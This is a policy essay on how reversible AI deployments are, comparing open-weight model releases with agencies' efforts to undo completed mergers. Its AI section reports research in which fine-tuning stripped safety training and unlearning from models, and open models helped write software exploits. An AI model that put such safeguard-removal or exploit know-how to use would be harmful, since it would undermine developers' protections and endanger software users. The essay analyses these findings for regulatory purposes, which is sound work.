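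Old models and datasets do fall out of use. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. The two teams searched differently, so the real fall may have been smaller. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 was almost two years old when Runway deleted it, and it was still popular a year later. Businesses switch to newer models because they work better, but someone making fake nude pictures of a classmate may not need a better model.

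### Building safety into the weights

Developers cannot correct other people's copies of a model, so some try to make it safe before release in a way that others can't easily undo. Ordinary safety training is not enough, because it teaches a model to refuse certain requests but leaves most of the knowledge needed to answer them in place. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200. Tse and colleagues add that people can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further on harmless data. A good result in a safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence that its derivatives are safe.

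One alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts that could help someone make a biological weapon, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps of further training. Che and colleagues had undone leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. The tests differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that leaving knowledge out of training works much better than trying to remove it afterwards.

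Filtering training data can't remove every danger, because a model can still reason about a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. It also suits biology better than hacking. Much of the danger in biology lies in specialised facts that most customers never need, whereas a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws has most of the skills to exploit them. A developer that filters badly may have to repeat the training, which is very expensive for a leading model.

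Another approach is to train a model to resist later attempts to change its behaviour. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that its safeguards survived a wide range of attacks, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) showed that small changes to the attacks could defeat such protections. A regulator should be wary of a developer's assurance that nobody has broken its safeguards yet, because attackers can keep trying for years once the weights are public.

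Moonshot took a more direct approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. This should stop some casual misuse. It is less clear how much of the ability someone else could restore with further training, and outsiders could start testing that only once they had the weights.

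Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that this version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to the biological abilities available to the public, but published the weights anyway. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had done about as well on the test.

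### How much harm does a release add?

OpenAI was comparing its model with what people could already get. Kapoor and colleagues call the difference marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible. On this view, the irreversibility of a release matters only if the release allows harm that would not otherwise happen. If criminals could do the same damage with a search engine, retrieving every copy of the weights would not prevent it.

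To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues first identify a specific threat and who is behind it. They then ask how much of the harm from this threat already happens without open models and how well existing defences work. Next they look for evidence of what open models add, and consider how easily society could defend itself against any added risk. Finally, they state their assumptions. They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found that six were incomplete and so could not show that open models increased the risk.

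They also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They considered the marginal risk from fake intimate images considerable, because people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and victims had already suffered.

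The judgement about images has held up. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models but supported a crackdown on models made for this purpose. After Civitai's ban, such a crackdown would have to cover several sites at once.

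The judgement about software flaws now looks out of date. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release. Criminals might not need to remove any safeguards. CAISI, the US government's testing group, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits with its safeguards in place.

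Whether an open-weight release adds risk depends partly on how long closed models have had the same capabilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimated on October 16 that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

Other measurements give different lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI's comparisons put the same model about six months behind overall but only four in cybersecurity, so cybersecurity is not always where open models are weakest. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public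 test, deliberately or not, so Raschka's three-month figure may understate the lag.

These lags partly support Kapoor and colleagues. By the time an open model gains an ability, a closed model has usually had it for months, so publishing the weights rarely introduces an entirely new ability. But a closed model's host can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve the safeguards. These controls are imperfect, and Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. The marginal risk of the open version is the harm these controls would have prevented, which may be small for phishing emails and much larger for a long cyberattack that a host would have a good chance of noticing.

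The comparison also changes when the public cannot use the closed model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations. AISI counts the model's gains in cyber ability among the largest it has seen. If open models lag by six to seven months, one would reach a similar level in October or November 2026, although a jump that large could take longer to match. That would be the first model with such abilities that most people could use. The White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

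The lag also limits what a regulator gains by shutting down a hosted model. If the US government had never let Fable 5 return after June 2026, an open model would still have matched it in cybersecurity around the turn of the year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nobody could then have withdrawn that ability. The shutdown would have delayed its spread by only about half a year, unless governments also stopped the open release.

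A more basic problem with the marginal-risk argument is that a developer has to estimate the risk before release, but irreversibility matters most when someone discovers a harm afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover risks nobody has thought of, and that it cannot settle by itself whether to release a model, since it does not weigh the benefits. Also, if each developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, the small increases can add up to a large one that nobody assessed.

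The argument is therefore convincing for most open models, which are well behind the best available tools and add little danger. It is much weaker for the few that lead the open models in an ability such as hacking. For those, Tse and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin than for closed models, because the developer has so few ways to step in after release.

Once such an ability is public, the remaining option is to reduce the harm it does. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. In the Firefox example, the police could deter attackers by prosecuting them, Mozilla could deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and companies could keep backups. These measures work however many copies of the model exist, but they take time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four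 months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time.

### Benefits that nobody can withdraw

The permanence of an open release also protects people who use it for good purposes. When the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, British hospitals that used it had to wait or change models. If they had run downloaded weights on their own machines, neither Anthropic nor the US government could have cut them off. Scientists can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same open model years later. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents such repeats.

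Open models can help defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic named Papadatos called this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face, a company full of AI engineers, was also better placed to use an open model in an emergency than most victims would be.

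A user with a private copy still depends on others for chips, electricity and better models, and has to install its own fixes. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer's fix for a flaw in an open model reaches only the people who choose to adopt it. An American company that has built its product on Chinese weights is therefore only partly independent. Beijing cannot switch off the copy the company already has, but it could stop Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing the next model.

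## What happened when agencies tried to undo completed mergers?

When a competition agency concludes that a planned merger will hurt customers, it can try to block the deal or allow it on conditions, known as merger remedies. A structural remedy changes who owns what, usually through a divestiture, which is the sale of part of the business. A behavioural remedy sets rules for how the merged company acts, such as requiring it to supply its rivals on fair terms. Once the merger has closed, the agency can no longer block it, so it has to restore competition that the merger may already have ended.

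American law sets no deadline for challenging a completed merger. The Justice Department and the FTC can challenge a merger before or after it closes, and the legal test is the same, according to the agencies' submission reproduced in the OECD's *Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022). For decades after the main merger law, the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, most of their merger cases concerned completed mergers.

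### The El Paso case and the law of 1976

In the 1950s Pacific Northwest Pipeline wanted to sell its surplus natural gas in California, where El Paso Natural Gas was the only supplier. El Paso bought the company. The Justice Department sued, and after seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to divest the company "without delay". The divestiture took another ten years, according to a speech by Baer (1996), then head of the FTC's competition bureau.

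The El Paso Natural Gas case went to the Supreme Court eight times. In 1967 the Court threw out a settlement and again demanded complete divestiture, according to the synopsis in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (D. Colo. 1972). A court in Utah then wrote a new decree, which led to another appeal. In 1971 the federal district court in Colorado was still deciding how to divide the gas reserves.

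A government lawyer who worked on the case told the Senate that the divestiture eventually succeeded. But it had occupied hundreds of lawyers and accountants, and the western gas market had gone without competition for a decade after the Supreme Court's first ruling. El Paso earned an estimated $10 million for each year it kept the company.

El Paso was an extreme case, but other companies had the same reasons to delay. They could close a deal before the government heard about it, collect the profits and fight slowly in court. The government won about 90% of its merger cases in this period, but it asked for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case is decided, in only 50 of the 167 challenges it filed between 1956 and 1971. Congress found that the average case against a completed merger took five to six years. By then the buyer had often replaced the other company's equipment,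 dismissed or moved its managers and merged its brands, so there was no longer a separate business to sell.

Elzinga (1967), in *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases*, used agency and court files to examine the results of 39 merger cases the government had won. He assessed whether the divested firm was independent and viable, and how long the process had taken. Leaving time aside, he rated the outcome successful in 6 cases, sufficient in 4, deficient in 8 and unsuccessful in 21, so about three quarters fell short. When he also counted delay, he rated more than three quarters unsuccessful.

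Baer put the share of cases that Elzinga found deficient or unsuccessful higher, at 90%, which probably reflects the stricter version that counts delay. Only four cases passed. In three, the government had stopped the merger before it closed, and in the fourth, the buyer had acquired only stock, which is easier to resell than a business that has been absorbed.

In *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?* (1969), Elzinga explained that undoing a merger required someone to rebuild a firm that no longer existed, decide which of the buyer's assets belonged to it, and find a suitable new owner. The government often avoided these problems by accepting orders about how the merged company should market its products. Elzinga found these orders ineffective and hard or costly to enforce.

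Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify both agencies, supply basic information and wait before closing. If an agency is concerned about the deal, it can send a "second request" for more documents, and the companies can't close until they have largely complied and a further waiting period has passed. Delay now costs the companies money, so they have a reason to cooperate.

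Baer illustrated the change with another gas merger. In 1995 Questar, the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, planned to buy half of Kern River, its only potential competitor. The FTC learned of the plan in advance and found that Questar had already cut some customers' prices to stop them switching. It authorised seeking an injunction, and the companies gave up the deal within months. Baer was defending a law his own bureau used daily and chose a case that suited his argument, but the two mergers were similar enough to make the comparison useful.

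Agencies continued to challenge completed mergers after the Act. Smaller deals are exempt from notification, and between 2009 and 2013 they accounted for nearly 20% of the Justice Department's merger investigations. The agencies can also challenge a deal that they reviewed and let through, because under the Act a decision not to sue is not an approval, but they hardly ever do. *Disentangling Consummated Mergers* cites a count of at least four such challenges since 2001 from Patel's *Merger Breakups* (2020), and *A Proposal to Invigorate Ex Post Merger Policy* calls them extremely rare. Most modern attempts to undo a merger have therefore involved deals that no agency had examined beforehand.

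### Remedies before and after closing

The best comparison of early and late remedies is a 2017 FTC study of 89 merger orders the agency issued between 2006 and 2012. The FTC did case studies of 50 orders, interviewing people in each market and requiring the main competitors to provide seven years of sales figures. It evaluated 15 others, on supermarkets, pharmacies, funeral homes and clinics, by sending questionnaires to the companies that had bought the divested assets. The remaining 24 concerned medicines.

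In the case studies, a remedy counted as a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two to three years. It was a qualified success if competition took longer to return, and a failure if competition did not return. Across the 50 orders, 69% were successes, 14% were qualified successes, and the remaining 17% were failures.

The study also separated orders agreed before a merger closed from those imposed afterwards.

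| Outcome, as a share of orders | Remedy before closing | Remedy after closing |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 75% | 26% |
| Qualified success | 6% | 52% |
| Failure | 19% | 22% |

Outright failure was about equally common whether the FTC acted before or after a merger closed. The main difference was that competition usually came back promptly when the FTC acted before closing, and slowly or incompletely when it acted afterwards.

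The right-hand column covers only about eight orders and nine buyers, so a single order can change the failure rate by more than 12 percentage points. The difference between 19% and 22% therefore isn't meaningful. Two failures in eight would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%, so the study can't rule out that late remedies fail more often than early ones.

The difference in full success is harder to explain by chance. If late remedies had the same 75% chance of full success as early ones, eight attempts would produce two or fewer full successes less than 1% of the time.

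Some of the gap exists because the two companies are still competing before a merger closes, so a remedy only has to keep things as they are. After closing, a new owner has to win back customers and rebuild whatever the merged company dropped. Even when that works, customers may have paid higher prices for years, and selling a factory does not return that money to them.

The FTC dealt with two more completed mergers by changing contracts, without a divestiture. Neither case required rebuilding a business, so they provide little evidence of how hard it is to separate companies.

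The success of a divestiture also depends on what is sold. According to the FTC, every divestiture of an ongoing business in the case studies succeeded. Buyers who received only selected assets, such as one product line and a few patents, succeeded less often, though most still did. Years after a merger closes, there is less likely to be an ongoing business left to sell.

### What became of the divested businesses

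Results were worse in a larger set of completed mergers. *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2025) collected all 48 American enforcement actions against completed mergers from 2001 to 2023. In 44% of cases, the divested assets were no longer in the market two to four years later. That percentage can only describe cases in which the merged company sold something, and there were fewer than 48 of those because some remedies dealt only with conduct.

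Only two of the 48 actions ended with a purely structural remedy. Most combined a divestiture with conduct rules, and the agencies relied on conduct rules alone more often when they had waited longer to act. The divested assets were more likely to survive if the agency had moved quickly, if the companies had notified the agency of the merger in advance, and if the buyer was an independent company rather than the original owner or a start-up, according to Kwoka and Valletti's summary of their work.

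Speed very likely helps, because a business that has spent six months inside another company has probably kept more of its staff and customers than one that has spent six years there. But these patterns don't prove that speed causes survival, since an agency can move faster when a case is simple, and simple cases may also be easier to repair.

Survival is also a weak test of whether a remedy worked. A divested factory may stay open but be too small to affect prices, or its new owner may prefer not to compete hard. A factory may also close while a new company enters and brings prices down. Kwoka and Valletti say they could not assess whether the surviving assets restored competition. They treat the survival rate as an upper limit on success, which is reasonable in most cases but ignores new entrants.

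Whether a divested business counts as a survivor also depends on when researchers check. In 2010 ProMedica, a hospital group in Toledo, Ohio, took over a nearby hospital called St. Luke's. The FTC challenged the merger, a federal appeals court upheld a full divestiture in 2014, and the two separated in 2016. Another group later took over St. Luke's and closed it in 2023. A researcher checking in 2020 would have counted it as a survivor. The closure left patients in Toledo with one fewer hospital, though the remedy may not be to blame, since many hospitals closed in those years for reasons unrelated to mergers.

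A lenient test of success can make a remedy look more effective than it is. In a 1999 study, the FTC reported that 75% of its divestitures from the early 1990s had succeeded, but it counted a divestiture as successful if the buyer was still operating in the market.

The most detailed long-run evidence comes from supermarkets. Since 1990 the FTC has ordered merging chains to sell more than 600 stores. Dong, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Antitrust on Aisle Five*, traced 448 of them in government employment records. They compared each store with similar stores that other chains ran nearby but outside its local market, and followed both groups for five years.

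The divested stores did much worse than the comparison stores. Averaged over the five years, the share that had closed was 17 percentage points higher. Employment was 31% lower, counting both closures and staff cuts. The merging companies had bought back some of the stores that stayed open. At the five-year mark, the divested stores' survival rate was 20 points lower, or 27 points lower when Dong and colleagues counted the repurchased stores as lost.

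When Albertsons and Safeway merged in 2015, they had to sell 168 stores to four buyers. The largest buyer went bankrupt within nine months, and Albertsons bought back many of the stores.

Dong and colleagues looked for the cause in confidential company records, which they had for only a few mergers. In two of these, the stores that the companies gave up had been selling less than the nearby stores they kept, by 17% in one merger and 62% in the other. The merging companies usually propose which stores to sell and to whom, and they have a reason to offer their worst ones because they will have to compete with those stores afterwards.

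Results also depended on the buyer. In one divestiture with several buyers, long-run sales fell by about a third at stores that went to small chains but rose by 10% to 15% at stores that went to chains with at least 500 stores. A change of owner did little damage by itself, since sales fell by only about 2% in two ordinary supermarket deals and 8% in a third.

After its 1999 study, the FTC began to require a buyer in advance more often, and it shortened the time allowed for a sale. These reforms do not seem to have helped supermarkets in the long run. Over five years, employment fell by an average of 28% at stores sold before 2008 and 35% at those sold later.

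None of these deals was a completed merger that had to be undone. The FTC had reviewed them and allowed them on condition that the companies sold some stores, so the results are evidence about remedies set before closing, and they cast doubt on how well those remedies work. The FTC's 2017 study covered supermarkets only through questionnaires to buyers, who may not have wanted to admit to a bad purchase. Employment, however, is not a direct measure of competition. A store with fewer workers can still hold down its neighbour's prices, and Dong and colleagues cite earlier studies of particular industries that mostly found competition had survived.

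### Are these cases a fair test?

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison between early and late remedies is that the agencies selected the two sets of cases differently. Before a merger closes, the FTC can refuse a remedy that looks unworkable and sue to block the whole deal, so the early remedies in its study are mostly ones that staff expected to succeed. After closing, the FTC has to seek whatever remedy is still possible for the merged company. Some of the gap between 75% and 26% would therefore exist even if timing had no effect.

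The choice of cases can also make late remedies look better than they are, because agencies probably avoid cases in which they see no way to separate the companies. Baer said nobody knew how many cases the government had dropped before 1976 because "the eggs could not be unscrambled". If agencies still do this, the statistics leave out the mergers that are hardest to undo.

Another objection is that the FTC evaluated its own remedies in 2017. Its staff decided what counted as success, and its acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen, said that remedies worked "in the vast majority of cases". The seven years of sales data gave some protection against wishful thinking, and an agency that wanted to look good would have had little reason to report that only about a quarter of its late remedies fully succeeded. Self-assessment is more of a problem for the 75% figure, which the agency had an interest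 in keeping high. In the supermarket study, three of whose five authors work at the FTC, the agency's own economists reached much less favourable conclusions using records from another department.

Kwoka and Valletti are academics who want the agencies to block more mergers in advance, but they are not opposed to breaking up companies. In an earlier article, *Unscrambling the eggs*, they argued that people wrongly dismiss break-ups as impractical. They pointed to a substantial number that had succeeded. Some were in antitrust cases, more were in regulated industries, and most were in the private sector, where companies often restructure by choice.

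The two articles are compatible. A company that decides to split itself up can choose where and when to do it, and its shareholders profit if both halves do well, whereas a company under a court order has to create its own competitor. Voluntary break-ups show that separating a large business is technically possible, but not that an unwilling owner will do it well.

None of these studies has a true comparison group. Measuring the effect of delay would require similar mergers, randomly assigned to be remedied before or after closing. Dong and colleagues come closest to a controlled study, but they compare divested stores with ordinary ones, not early action with late action. The evidence that late remedies restore competition more slowly is fairly good, because the gap is large and has an obvious mechanism. It is still uncertain whether late remedies also fail outright more often.

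### Keeping the companies apart

In individual cases, agencies have had the most success undoing completed mergers when they kept the companies from combining operations during the proceedings.

| Merger | Time from closing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Otto Bock and Freedom | About 3 years | Freedom's business sold |
| Meta and Giphy | 3 years | Giphy sold |
| Illumina and Grail | Just under 3 years | Grail made independent |
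| Evanston Northwestern and Highland Park | 8 years to the final order | Still one company, with separate price negotiations |
| JELD-WEN and CMI | 12 years | One factory sold |
| Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | 13 years for Instagram and 11 for WhatsApp, to the trial court's judgment | Still one company |

In September 2017 Otto Bock, which makes artificial limbs, bought its competitor Freedom Innovations. The deal was exempt from notification, but the FTC began investigating almost immediately. In December the agency and Otto Bock signed a hold-separate agreement, which required Otto Bock to run Freedom as an independent business and to restore any staff, services and products it had already cut. An outside monitor and a manager oversaw the arrangement and met regularly with FTC staff.

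The agreement did not prevent all the damage. In the three months before it took effect, managers had told the two sales teams that their messages were now "aligned". The FTC also pointed out that two companies with one owner have less reason to compete, even if they work in separate buildings. But the agreement did preserve a business that could be sold. Otto Bock offered to give up part of what it had bought, but the FTC refused and ordered it to sell Freedom's entire business, except some artificial feet that a buyer might not need. The agency approved the buyer in December 2020.

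Such agreements require the company's consent and take staff time to supervise. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a court for a preliminary injunction, even after the merger closes. Courts have also ordered full divestitures without either safeguard. One did so after an Idaho hospital system took over a group of doctors at the end of 2012. The FTC sued within three months of that deal, so the two had not had long to combine.

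Meta, then called Facebook, bought Giphy, a library of short animated images, in May 2020 for a reported $400 million. The next month, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Meta to keep the two businesses separate, and it later fined Meta £50.5 million for deliberately failing to report on whether it was complying. In November 2021 the authority told Meta to sell Giphy. Meta appealed and lost on most points, and in 2023 it sold Giphy to the photo agency Shutterstock for $53 million.

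Meta lost most of what it had paid for Giphy, which might deter other buyers. It is less clear what British customers gained. The authority had objected partly because Giphy was starting to sell advertising and might have competed with Facebook. But Giphy had closed its advertising business at the time of the merger, so a new owner would have had to start it again.

Illumina makes machines that read DNA, and Grail uses them for a blood test that looks for signs of cancer. Illumina agreed to pay about $8 billion for Grail and closed the deal in August 2021, while the European Commission was still reviewing it. The Commission made Illumina keep Grail separate, prohibited the merger in 2022 and fined the company €432 million for closing early. The FTC also ordered Illumina to divest Grail. After an American appeals court sent the FTC's order back for reconsideration but agreed with most of its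 reasoning, Illumina agreed in December 2023 to divest Grail. In June 2024 it distributed most of Grail's shares to Illumina shareholders.

Grail was easy to separate because it had remained a separate company, but the process was still expensive. Illumina wrote down Grail's value by $3.9 billion in 2022 alone, although much of that reflected falling share prices and doubts about Grail's prospects, which would have hurt any owner.

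In September 2024, less than three months after the separation, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had lacked the authority to review the deal. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine, but Grail remained independent. The court ruled on jurisdiction, not on whether the merger was harmful, and the American case might have forced a sale anyway. Still, the Commission could cancel the fine much more easily than it could reverse the divestiture.

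### When the companies have already combined

Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, which ran two hospitals near Chicago, bought a third, Highland Park, in January 2000. The FTC did not sue until 2004. It found that the merger had allowed Evanston to raise its prices substantially, and a judge at the agency ordered Evanston to divest Highland Park. In 2007 the FTC's commissioners agreed that the merger was illegal but rejected the divestiture. The hospitals had been combined for seven years, and patients had come to rely on Highland Park's new heart surgery programme and shared computer records, which it might have lost if it became independent.

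The commissioners instead told Evanston to set up separate teams to negotiate prices with health insurers, one for Highland Park and one for the other two hospitals. Insurers could then, in theory, get the teams to compete on price. But both teams worked for the same owner, which would be paid whichever hospital the insurer chose. Elzinga had criticised this kind of conduct order forty years earlier, and the FTC adopted one because it had waited too long for a better remedy.

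Litigation could still be slow after El Paso. In 2012 the door maker JELD-WEN bought CMI, a competitor that also made door skins, the moulded panels on the front and back of a door. The Justice Department reviewed the deal and took no action. A customer, Steves and Sons, sued in 2016 and won an order requiring JELD-WEN to sell one of CMI's factories. An appeals court upheld the order in 2021, and JELD-WEN completed the sale in January 2025.

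The court had appointed a special master, an outside expert, to run the sale, and he recommended excluding one bidder because its ownership of the factory might itself harm competition. The Justice Department supported him and also argued that when a merger is many years old, a court may need to order more than a divestiture, because the market around the factory has changed too. Long litigation can therefore reduce the number of suitable buyers as well as what the company can sell.

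Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 are the best-known mergers that an agency reviewed, allowed and later challenged. Arnold & Porter (2020) observed that the review of completed mergers, once a topic for antitrust textbooks, had become front-page news by 2020. In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook (now Meta) and asked the court to make it sell both companies. By then Facebook had connected the services' technology and advertising, and Kwoka and Valletti cite WhatsApp as an example of how such integration makes a remedy harder.

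In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in its case against Meta, so the court never considered how to separate the merged companies. He held that the FTC had to show that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the judgment, regardless of whether it had one earlier, and that the agency had not done so. He found that people had moved towards watching videos from strangers, and that Meta's apps now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram, went to looking at posts from friends. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

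The ruling does not establish that the purchases were harmless in 2012 and 2014. Instagram might have become a strong competitor to Facebook if it had stayed independent, but nobody can know now. Later evidence was supposed to make a second review more accurate, but it was about a different market, in which the judge found no monopoly to break up.

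## How far do the merger findings apply to AI?

The argument from mergers to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Completed mergers are hard to undo.
2. The reasons are that the companies have integrated, the agency has acted late and customers have lost their alternatives.
3. AI deployments share these causes.
4. Regulators should therefore rely less on acting after an AI system's release.

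The record supports the claim that completed mergers are hard to undo, though mostly in the sense that competition returns slowly. In the FTC's 2017 study, late remedies fully succeeded far less often than early ones, but outright failure was about equally common. Early remedies can disappoint too. *Fixing the Fix* (Moss, 2024) cites a study in which prices rose about as much after mergers with divestitures as after mergers cleared without remedies. Agencies ask for divestitures in the riskier deals, so prices might have risen even more without them. Still, the finding suggests that conditional approval may not work as well as refusal. An AI regulator that allows a model's release in return for promised safeguards is also relying on conditions.

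Another important cause, missing from the list, is that agencies often don't hear about a merger in time. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann studied about 4,000 ownership changes among American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. Only around half were large enough that the companies had to notify the government. Other things being equal, exemption from notification made enforcement about 90% less likely. The FTC almost never acted against exempt deals, even when they left patients in an area with a single provider.

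Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, had already found a similar pattern across the economy. After Congress raised the size threshold for notification in 2001, investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Mergers therefore seem hard to undo partly because regulators don't find out about some of them. A duty to report could help even if the regulator had no power to withhold approval.

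### Which causes AI shares

Whether AI deployments share the causes of failed divestitures depends on the form of release. The table compares six causes with their closest counterparts in AI.

| Cause of failure in mergers | Hosted model | Integrated model | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed assets | None; the model stays on known servers | Close; software and workflows grow around the model | Partial; other developers blend the weights into their own models |
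| Dispersed staff | None | Close; people who used to do the work have left | None, unless an organisation has built the model into its work |
| Transferred customers | Weak; most can switch | Partial; contracts and security approvals slow them down | Weak; users can switch, but nobody can make them |
| Shared information | Partial; people keep answers and can train other models on them | Partial; past outputs stay in files and decisions | Much worse than in a merger; the weights themselves are out |
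| Late action | Partial; the release is public but the harm may not be | Close; errors can build up unseen for years | Close; a delay of days can be too long |
| Weak buyers | None | Partial; a new supplier has to do the job | None |

Mixed assets make a merger hard to undo because the buyer may have closed one of two factories or moved both companies onto one computer system. Palantir faced a similar problem when it had to rebuild parts of Maven to remove Claude. But software can be copied, unlike a factory, so an organisation can run the old and new systems side by side until the new one works, and keep the old one in storage in case the regulator changes its mind.

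Staffing may make integrated AI harder to reverse than a merger. A divested business can often hire people from elsewhere in its industry, but if every insurer has used software to sort its claims for a decade, few people may still know how to do it by hand. Hosted models don't have this problem, because the developer needs only a few engineers to switch one off.

A divested business also has to win back the customers it lost to the merged company. An AI regulator usually only needs customers to stop using the harmful model, though they may switch to another that does the same harm.

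After a divestiture, managers of the merged companies still know each other's prices, plans and customer lists, though much of this knowledge goes out of date within a few years. Saved answers from a hosted model are fairly similar to this knowledge, except that a model trained on them can keep producing new answers. An open-weight release shares the whole product, which can stay useful for a long time, as the downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 show.

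Regulators can act late in both fields, but for different reasons. Bougette, Budzinski and Marty (2024), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post in Competition Law Enforcement*, point out that companies can hardly keep a large merger secret, because it involves stock markets and many people. Developers usually announce their models too, but an agency may not see how an organisation uses a model internally, or that many separate complaints have the same cause.

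The EU's code of practice for the most capable models, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, is meant to shorten this delay. Developers who sign it agree to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to someone's health within fifteen. Each period begins when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. This may work well for a cyberattack, but it will probably work less well for a model inside a benefits office, where each wrong decision looks like an ordinary mistake and the developer never sees the case file.

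The problem of weak buyers in divestitures doesn't really arise when the aim is to stop a harmful use of AI. According to Moss, the buyer in a divestiture has to operate without help from the merging companies, look after the assets and quickly restore the lost competition. Many buyers can't do this. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, describes a remedy that failed when the company that had taken over the divested business left the market. An organisation replacing an AI model also needs a competent supplier, but it can choose among companies that already sell a working product, and try another if the new model disappoints.

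### Stopping a use or creating a competitor

The lack of a buyer reflects the main difference between the two fields. The FTC (1999) called divestiture orders fundamentally different from its other orders, which typically require a company to perform certain actions. A divestiture must result in a business that competes, and this depends on people the order doesn't bind, such as the buyer, its lenders and its customers. In older guidance on remedies, the US Justice Department (DOJ) said that after a completed merger it would seek a remedy that effectively restores competition, which could mean unwinding the whole deal.

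An order against an AI system often has the much simpler aim of stopping people from using it for something. The developer of a hosted model can do this alone. That is why Anthropic could obey the June order in hours, while Otto Bock took about three years to sell Freedom even though the FTC had kept the two businesses separate. By this measure, a hosted model is easier to undo than almost any merger, so the merger statistics understate the chances of successfully withdrawing a hosted model.

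The merger findings are a better guide to AI deployments that can't be reversed just by stopping their use. If a hospital has come to depend on a model, someone has to provide a safe replacement before the regulator can end the old service, and the replacement may perform badly, as a weak buyer of a divested business may. If a public body has already made thousands of wrong decisions, the state has to restore what people lost. The Dutch recovery operation has more in common with the El Paso case than with the suspension of Fable 5.

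Open-weight releases are harder to undo than any merger, at least if undoing means getting everything back. Even El Paso, which resisted for 17 years, was a single company that could be found, and a court could order it to hand over pipelines that nobody could duplicate. The EU code asks developers to keep a secure internal register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, which could, in principle, let them account for every copy. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can make copies that the register doesn't list.

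The harm from a merger can also shrink without any order from an agency, because a new company can enter the market and bring prices down. Published weights lack a similar remedy, since releasing a newer AI model doesn't remove the existing copies of the old one.

### Changing the terms

Agencies have sometimes changed contracts to avoid having to rebuild a company. In 2012, the FTC took this approach with a hospital group in Reno, Nevada, that had bought the practices of most of the area's heart specialists. It made the group suspend the clauses that stopped the doctors from working for competitors, so that up to ten could leave. The FTC didn't have to find a buyer or divide any equipment.

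One British merger remedy combined a change of terms with a transfer. When Reckitt Benckiser bought the K-Y brand of lubricants, another company, Thornton and Ross, received a licence to use the K-Y name in the UK. The CMA sees positive signs that the remedy will work, because Thornton and Ross launched its own replacement brand in 2023. The licence gave the new competitor time to establish itself, which an immediate sale of factories and staff might not have done.

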